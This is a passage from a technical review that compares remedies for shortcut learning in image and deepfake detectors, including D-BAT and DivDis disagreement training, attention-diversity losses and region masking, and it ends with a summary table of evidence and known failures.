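averaged over the unlabelled examples. The loss is 1.71 when both classifiers give 0.9, and 0.20 when one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. DivDis instead penalises the mutual information between the two sets of answers, which is zero when one classifier's answers reveal nothing about the other's. It also keeps each classifier's mix of answers close to the mix of labels in the training data.

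D-BAT favours classifiers that disagree on every unlabelled example, while DivDis favours classifiers that agree on about half of them. In the stacked-image example, suppose the first classifier uses the digit. If the digit is wrong for every unlabelled image, a second classifier that uses the vehicle disagrees with the first on all of them, as D-BAT favours. If the digit is wrong for only half of the images, the two classifiers disagree on that half. This fits DivDis, but D-BAT penalises the vehicle classifier for the half where they agree.

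Benoit and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. Each method did best with its own mix of unlabelled data and lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy with other mixes. If the digit indicated the correct class for nearly all the unlabelled images, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance. The best choice of network and pretraining beat the second best by up to 20 percentage points. Training more than two classifiers gave no meaningful improvement. All these results assume that someone picks the best classifier after training, which in practice requires human judgement or some labelled examples from the new conditions.

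These methods constrain classifiers' decisions, so two classifiers can't satisfy the constraint by detecting the same trace in different regions. For a forgery detector, the unlabelled videos would have to include some where the trace and the edit imply different labels, such as authentic clips that have passed through an autoencoder.

### Measured and inferred comparisons

Few experiments compare these remedies directly with an attention-diversity loss. Ablations by Zhao and colleagues partly compare one with attention-guided blurring, and ablations by Kundu and colleagues compare one with added game footage.

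Cheng and colleagues report an average AUC of 62.7% for a detector called MAT, which is probably Zhao and colleagues' multi-attention network. A plain EfficientNet averaged 62.9%, and an EfficientNet trained with region masks averaged 71.7%. These results favour masking, but the set-ups may differ. Cheng and colleagues report a score of only 57.2% for MAT on Celeb-DF, about 10 points below the figure Zhao and colleagues reported for their network.

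Benoit and colleagues also write that disagreement-based methods do much better than methods that make models' input gradients differ, at least when the shortcut matches the label almost perfectly. Gradient penalties are related to attention-diversity losses, but they act on input gradients rather than attention.

This section's other comparisons with attention-diversity losses are inferences from how the methods work. The figures in the table come from different tasks and data sets, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

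| Remedy | What it constrains | What it must know | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-diversity loss | Attention maps, or the features they collect | Nothing about the shortcut | UNITE's accuracy on DeMamba rose from 61% to 87% | Heads can all use one whole-frame trace (inferred) |
| Panoptic Patch Learning | Features of every patch | Which patches are synthetic | 97.2% accuracy on GenImage | CLIP version flagged 17% of fakes on Chameleon |
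| One loss per crop | Each crop's prediction | That the whole image is synthetic | Gains of 15 to 23 points on GenImage, with some models chosen on test data | At best flagged 38% of fakes on Chameleon |
| Region masking | Use of favoured regions | Heatmaps from trained detectors | Mean AUC gain of 6 points on new face forgeries | AUC still only 66% to 72% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | Use of regions that separate two classes | Class labels | Vision transformer gained 3.7 points on ImageNet-R | ResNet-101 gained only 1.6 points |
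| Paired videos | Cues that a fake shares with its source | The source of each fake | Mean AUC of 90.0%, against 85.3% unpaired | No signal from regions that the edit left alone |
| Last-layer retraining | Weights on features already learned | The shortcut, plus balanced examples | Networks that relied on backgrounds had still learned the birds | Cannot recover a cue that the network never learned |
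| Trained disagreement | Predictions on unlabelled data | Unlabelled data with a suitable mix of cues | Strong results when the shortcut almost always matches the label | Lost up to 30 points with the wrong mix |
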